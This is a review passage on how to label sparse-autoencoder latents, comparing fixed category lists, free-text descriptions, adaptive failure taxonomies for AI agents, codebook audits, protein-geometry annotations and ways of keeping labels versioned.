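Zierstek and colleagues used a closed list of labels to search a sparse autoencoder with 82,944 latents. A language model marked the words in each text that expressed a given label, and a program looked for latents that were active on or near those words. A language model then gave each candidate latent a new free-text name based on the passages that activated it. They kept the original label only as a record of how the search had found the latent.

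After further tests, the researchers reported six patterns, including high-stakes conflict and survival at a cost. The study doesn't show how much of the dictionary such a list could cover. The labels came from the texts rather than the latents, so the search would miss a latent for anything the language model hadn't noticed in the texts.

An earlier study of photographs, *Natural Vocabulary Emerges from Free-Form Annotations* (Pont-Tuset, Gygli and Ferrari, 2019), measured what a list made in advance leaves out. In the study, 124 people clicked on objects in 15,100 images and typed whatever name came to mind. A program corrected the spelling and matched each name to an existing hierarchy of more than 30,000 kinds of physical object. When a name was ambiguous, the program used the names other people had given to the same spot. For example, "bun" can mean bread or a hairstyle, but it probably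 means bread if someone else typed "food". In a random sample of 100 matched names, 89 were matched to the right meaning.

The full set of names covered 4,020 classes. For 100 of the images, experts had already labelled everything that belonged to a standard list of 600 classes. The free names for those images covered 516 classes, and 170 of these (33%) were not on the list. The most common classes missing from the list were ordinary things such as sky, signs and walls.

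A list of 4,020 classes is too long for many purposes, and 62% of the classes had fewer than ten examples. Pont-Tuset and colleagues therefore wrote a program that picks the best list of a given size. It balances *coverage*, the share of labels that fall under a category on the list, against *specificity*, the share of covered labels whose exact class is on the list. Suppose that, of 100 labels, 40 are for expired documents, 25 for expired passports, 20 for expired food, 5 for expired items in general and 10 for Tuesday. The table compares three lists of two categories.

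| List | Coverage | Specificity | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expired item, Tuesday | 100% | 15% | 58% |
| Expired document, Tuesday | 75% | 67% | 71% |
| Expired document, expired food | 85% | 71% | 78% |

With equal weights, the last list is the best. It leaves out Tuesday and the general labels, but most of the labels it covers keep their exact meaning.

On the photographs, a list of 80 classes chosen this way had higher coverage and specificity than the standard list of 600. The comparison favours the new list because the program chose its classes to score well on the same labels. The method also relied on an existing hierarchy of physical objects. Many features, such as a latent for words that begin with "Tor", would not fit in such a hierarchy.

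### Does a grown list work better than a handmade one?

The most direct test classifies failures of AI agents rather than features of neural networks. *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them* (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that reads records of an agent's work and produces a short list of the ways it fails. The list has three fixed headings, which cover failures of the whole system, failures specific to one role, and failures of subject knowledge. Language models propose entries under each heading from the records and merge duplicates. Four language models then apply the draft list to new records, and the system revises the list if they disagree too often.

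The test used 117 records that four software experts had already annotated with a handmade list of 20 categories. The same panel of language models, with the same prompts, annotated the records once with the handmade list and once with the new one. The models' agreement with the experts was measured by Cohen's kappa, which, like Fleiss' pi, corrects for chance. On the broad area of each failure, kappa was 0.516 with the handmade list and 0.682 with the new one, even though the experts had used the handmade list.

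Only the vocabulary changed, so it must explain the difference. However, the result covers broad areas of failure, not exact categories. Agreement also depends on who applies the list. When four copies of one model replaced the mixed panel, agreement with the new list fell to 0.625.

A list that fits one system closely may fit others badly. Cemri and colleagues built separate lists of failures for six kinds of task and measured each pair's overlap as the number of shared entries divided by the number of distinct entries across both lists. The average was 0.14, which is about the overlap between two lists of 20 entries that share five. When they reduced the lists to general kinds of failure, such as getting stuck in a loop, the average rose to 0.50. Similarly, if two teams each built a list from their own dictionary of latents, they could probably compare only the broadest categories.

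### Broad categories with descriptions underneath

A team can also keep both the category and the description permanently. The latent for expired documents might have the category "time and quantity" and a full description, with a note that it fires weakly on food. Analysts count the categories and read the descriptions to see what a category contains. A latent that fits no category goes under "uncategorised" and keeps its description.

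In *Illusory Pattern Perception Drives Spurious Inference in Large Language Models*, Mai, Shao and colleagues (2026) tested how reliably people can assign such broad categories to latents. They were studying whether language models infer connections that the evidence doesn't support, and which latents are involved. Their list had two general categories, for grammatical structure and for instructions, and five more for each of three tasks, such as "negative behaviours" and "causal reasoning". Labellers could also choose "uncategorised".

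GPT-4o suggested categories for each latent from the words and passages that activated it most. Two experts then assigned categories independently, and a third settled their disagreements. The two experts agreed on 84.2% of the latents, with a kappa of 0.79. These figures imply that they would have agreed on about 25% by chance.

This is much higher than the agreement among neuroscientists who named cell types from images, but both experts saw GPT-4o's suggestions while they worked. If both accepted the suggestion for the same 70% of latents and agreed on half of the rest, they would agree on 85% overall, despite agreeing only half the time when they judged for themselves. Kappa doesn't correct for this because it adjusts only for the agreement expected by chance, given how often each expert uses each category. Hiding the suggestions for a random half of the latents would show how much they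 affect agreement.

The instructions also don't cover latents with a clear meaning that isn't on the list. Experts were to choose "uncategorised" when the evidence didn't support any single interpretation, so they may force such a latent into the nearest category. Two separate options, "no clear pattern" and "clear pattern but no category", would avoid this, and the descriptions under the second could be used to add new categories.

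### A database first, then other labels

Researchers can use a good existing vocabulary for the latents it fits and describe the rest in other ways. Studies of protein models have often done this, taking names from a database for some latents and using a language model to describe others. *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (Setlur, Mihajlovic and Lee, 2026) adds measurements of a protein's shape, which can be used even when nobody has named the pattern.

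They studied the same small ESM-2 model as Simon and Zou, with 10,240 latents per layer. For each position in a protein, they took the 21 amino acids around it and calculated 44 numbers, most of which describe how that stretch of the chain bends, twists and touches other parts. For each latent, they trained a classifier to predict from these numbers where in a protein the latent fires. They then randomly shuffled the latent's firing positions within each protein and checked whether the classifier did better on the real positions.

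The table shows the share of latents that passed this test for database labels and for geometry. The last column, calculated from the paper's results, includes only latents that geometry predicts reasonably well, with a score above 0.3. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect and chance is about 0.01.

| Layer | Database label | Geometry | Geometry, score above 0.3 |
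|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 42% | 84% | about 4% |
| 4 | 61% | 93% | about 17% |
| 6 | 68% | 94% | about 8% |

Geometry matches more latents than the database does, but most of its matches are too weak to serve as labels. The database column also uses a low threshold, counting any match that is clearly better than chance. Under Simon and Zou's stricter test, 25% of latents in the best layer had a name.

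Geometry is also useful for latents that already have a name. Four latents in layer 4 share the database label "Histidine kinase/HSP90-like ATPase domain", but each fires on a different part of that domain. Setlur and colleagues found that geometry could tell apart 59% to 78% of latents with a shared label, depending on the layer. They counted two latents as different if their classifiers relied on different measurements, so some of the differences may come from noise in the classifiers.

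If a labeller stopped at the first method that gave a match, these four latents would look identical. Keeping the database name as the category and adding the geometry as a detail would be better. But a geometric label is a set of measurements, so a person or a language model still has to put it into words. The fixed and open parts can also be set up during training, as in TaxoSAE, which has a few named latents and thousands of free ones.

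### Checking and repairing the definitions

All these combinations need written definitions, and the definitions may cause a labeller's mistakes. In social science, a codebook is a set of categories with rules for applying them. Tai and Li (2026), in *When F1 Is Not Enough*, developed a way to audit codebooks that language models apply to political texts.

The audit starts with texts that people have already labelled. A language model labels them again from the codebook, and the researchers look for categories with many errors and pairs of categories that it often confuses. They read five to ten examples of each problem and decide on its cause:

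- The rule is clear, but the model did not follow it.
- The human label is wrong or inconsistent.
- The rule is vague or contradictory, and clearer wording would fix it.
- The codebook doesn't settle the question, so someone would have to invent a new rule.

Tai and Li rewrite a definition only when the wording is at fault. They then test the new version on texts they did not use in the audit.

One codebook that Tai and Li revised sorts news reports of political violence in Pakistan into 12 categories. The model did worst on "other", with an F1 of 0.40, and put 30% of the reports that belonged there under "assassination". The codebook defined "other" mainly as whatever did not fit elsewhere. Its definition of "assassination" was also unclear, because it seemed to include any body found with signs of violence. They rewrote the definition of "other" to state what belongs in it, and limited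 "assassination" to victims who were deliberately singled out. On new texts, the F1 for "other" rose from 0.429 to 0.535. The F1 for "riot" also rose, from 0.725 to 0.771, although its definition had not changed.

They did not change the definition of another weak category. Human labelers had classified nearly identical reports of security forces destroying suspected militants' homes sometimes as attacks on civilians and sometimes as attacks on fighters. Rewriting the definition to match these labels might have raised the score without making the category clearer.

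A revision can also help one model but hurt another. The second codebook covers how politicians assign credit and blame for the results of European summits. One change, meant to fix errors made by the model Gemma, raised Gemma's F1 for the affected category by 0.044 but lowered Llama's by 0.029. A team that switches to a new labelling model should therefore test its codebook again.

People have similar trouble applying definitions that someone else wrote. Trained coders who had helped refine the summit codebook reached an agreement of 0.78 on another measure that corrects for chance, while independent coders who had only the published version reached about 0.43. The original coders had probably settled many cases in discussion without writing down their decisions, so high agreement within one laboratory doesn't mean that another laboratory could apply the same categories to latents.

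None of these studies audited a codebook for latents, but the method should carry over. It needs latents with trusted labels, which are harder to obtain than labelled news reports because experts can't label a latent just by reading it. The labels would have to come from careful tests of what activates each latent and what it does.

### Which label for which use?

Giving each latent several labels probably works best for searching. Furnas and colleagues' result on aliases suggests storing a category, a description and some alternative wordings for each latent, so that "lapsed", "expired" and "out of date" all lead to the same one. The novel-writing study also suggests treating the matching label as a clue and checking it against the passages that activate the latent.

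Counting requires categories that everyone applies in the same way, and enough examples in each. In the photographs, the 100 most common of the 4,020 classes accounted for 74% of all labels, so most of the others were too rare for a count to mean much. Mai and colleagues used their broad categories to add up activation. For a category $C$, they calculated

$$\Delta S_C=\sum_{k\in C}\left(\bar{s}_k^{\,\text{new}}-\bar{s}_k^{\,\text{old}}\right)$$

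where $\bar{s}_k$ is the average total activation of latent $k$ under each of two prompts. If one latent for harmful acts rises from 10 to 14 and another falls from 6 to 5, the category rises by 3.

The same sum allows comparisons between models that have no latents in common. In one task, a model read about two groups of animals and chose a teammate from one of them. Both groups had the same proportion of good and bad behaviour, but the text described one group twice as often, and most models strongly preferred it. With a second prompt that included an instruction to compare proportions, activation in the "negative behaviours" category rose by 9.0% in a DeepSeek model, 16.7% in Llama and 12.9% in Gemma. The first two models used the same SAE, but Gemma had a different one, so the comparison with Gemma relied on the shared list of categories. However, the second prompt contains words such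 as "harmful" and "careless", which may have activated some of these latents directly.

Comparing datasets also requires a single list of categories. If an analyst builds a separate list from each dataset, some of the differences they find may come from the lists rather than the data. It is safer to pool the free-text labels from both datasets, build one list from them, and apply it to both.

Discovery depends more on free text, because a fixed list has no category for something its makers left out. The third of classes missing from the photograph list were familiar objects, and the gaps are likely to be larger for features, which nobody has catalogued. Researchers can also use measurements such as protein geometry to find patterns that have no name yet. A fixed list still helps people set aside what is already known and concentrate on the rest.

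Categories seem least useful for steering, which means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations. Mai and colleagues chose latents by how much their activation differed between the two prompts, without regard to category. Adjusting the ten latents with the largest differences raised the share of choices for the less-described group from 17% to 35% in Llama, from 28% to 57% in the DeepSeek model and from 11% to 32% in Gemma. An unbiased model would choose each group half the time. Mai and colleagues did not compare this method with choosing latents by label, so labels might still have helped.

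A label used for steering should be based on the latent's measured effects, because its name can be misleading. Zierstek and colleagues tested whether each latent raised the odds of words that fitted its name over words that did not. The latent for high-stakes conflict did so in 79% of cases and multiplied the odds of the fitting word by about 2.3 on average. A latent for secret or uncanny investigations did so in only 44% of cases. It favoured "secret" over "ordinary", but it roughly halved the odds of "conspiracy" against "romance", so someone who relied on its name to steer a story towards conspiracy would have pushed it the other way.

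An agent can also use labels while it works. Cemri and colleagues had a coding agent review its progress on 50 tasks. It solved 30 when it wrote free-text criticism, 34 when it checked for failures on a general handmade list, and 35 when it used a list developed from its own records. Named categories may help because the same mistakes recur, but differences of a few tasks in a single run could easily be due to chance.

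### Keeping labels up to date

As a taxonomy grows, changes to its categories can break comparisons with earlier results. Suppose version 1 has 60 latents under "expired documents" and 20 under "lapsed subscriptions". If version 2 merges these categories, anyone can add the old counts to get 80. If it splits "expired documents" into passports and certificates, someone has to look at the 60 latents again. Saved descriptions make this much easier, since a language model can often sort them without new activating passages.

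Redefining a category is more dangerous because its name stays the same. If "expired documents" starts to include food, the category will grow even though the dictionary of features hasn't changed. Researchers who publish a count should state which version of the category list they used, and each category should have an identifier that changes when its meaning does. Neuroscientists adopted similar standards for cell types.

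Lists of categories can change quickly. Cemri and colleagues tracked a list of failure types through an automated search for better maths agents, and it shrank from 36 types to 16. Late in the search, 12 of the 28 types on an intermediate version no longer occurred, partly because the agents had changed. Across 32 lists, a first round of revision reduced the median length only from 22.5 entries to 21, but one list lost 71% of its entries and another grew by 48%.

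Relabelling every latent after each revision could be expensive. At an assumed one cent per latent, a single pass over the five million latents that *Qwen-Scope* provides for its 64-layer model would cost more than $50,000. After a merge or a split, relabelling only the latents in the affected categories would usually be enough.

Labels can also drift when the list stays the same. A new version of the labelling model may apply a definition differently, as Gemma and Llama did, and a retrained SAE may have different latents. To tell these causes apart, a team can keep a few hundred latents with agreed labels and label them again whenever it changes models. If the new labels differ, the labeller has drifted. If they match but the counts for a new dictionary have changed, the cause is more likely the dictionary or the language model behind it.
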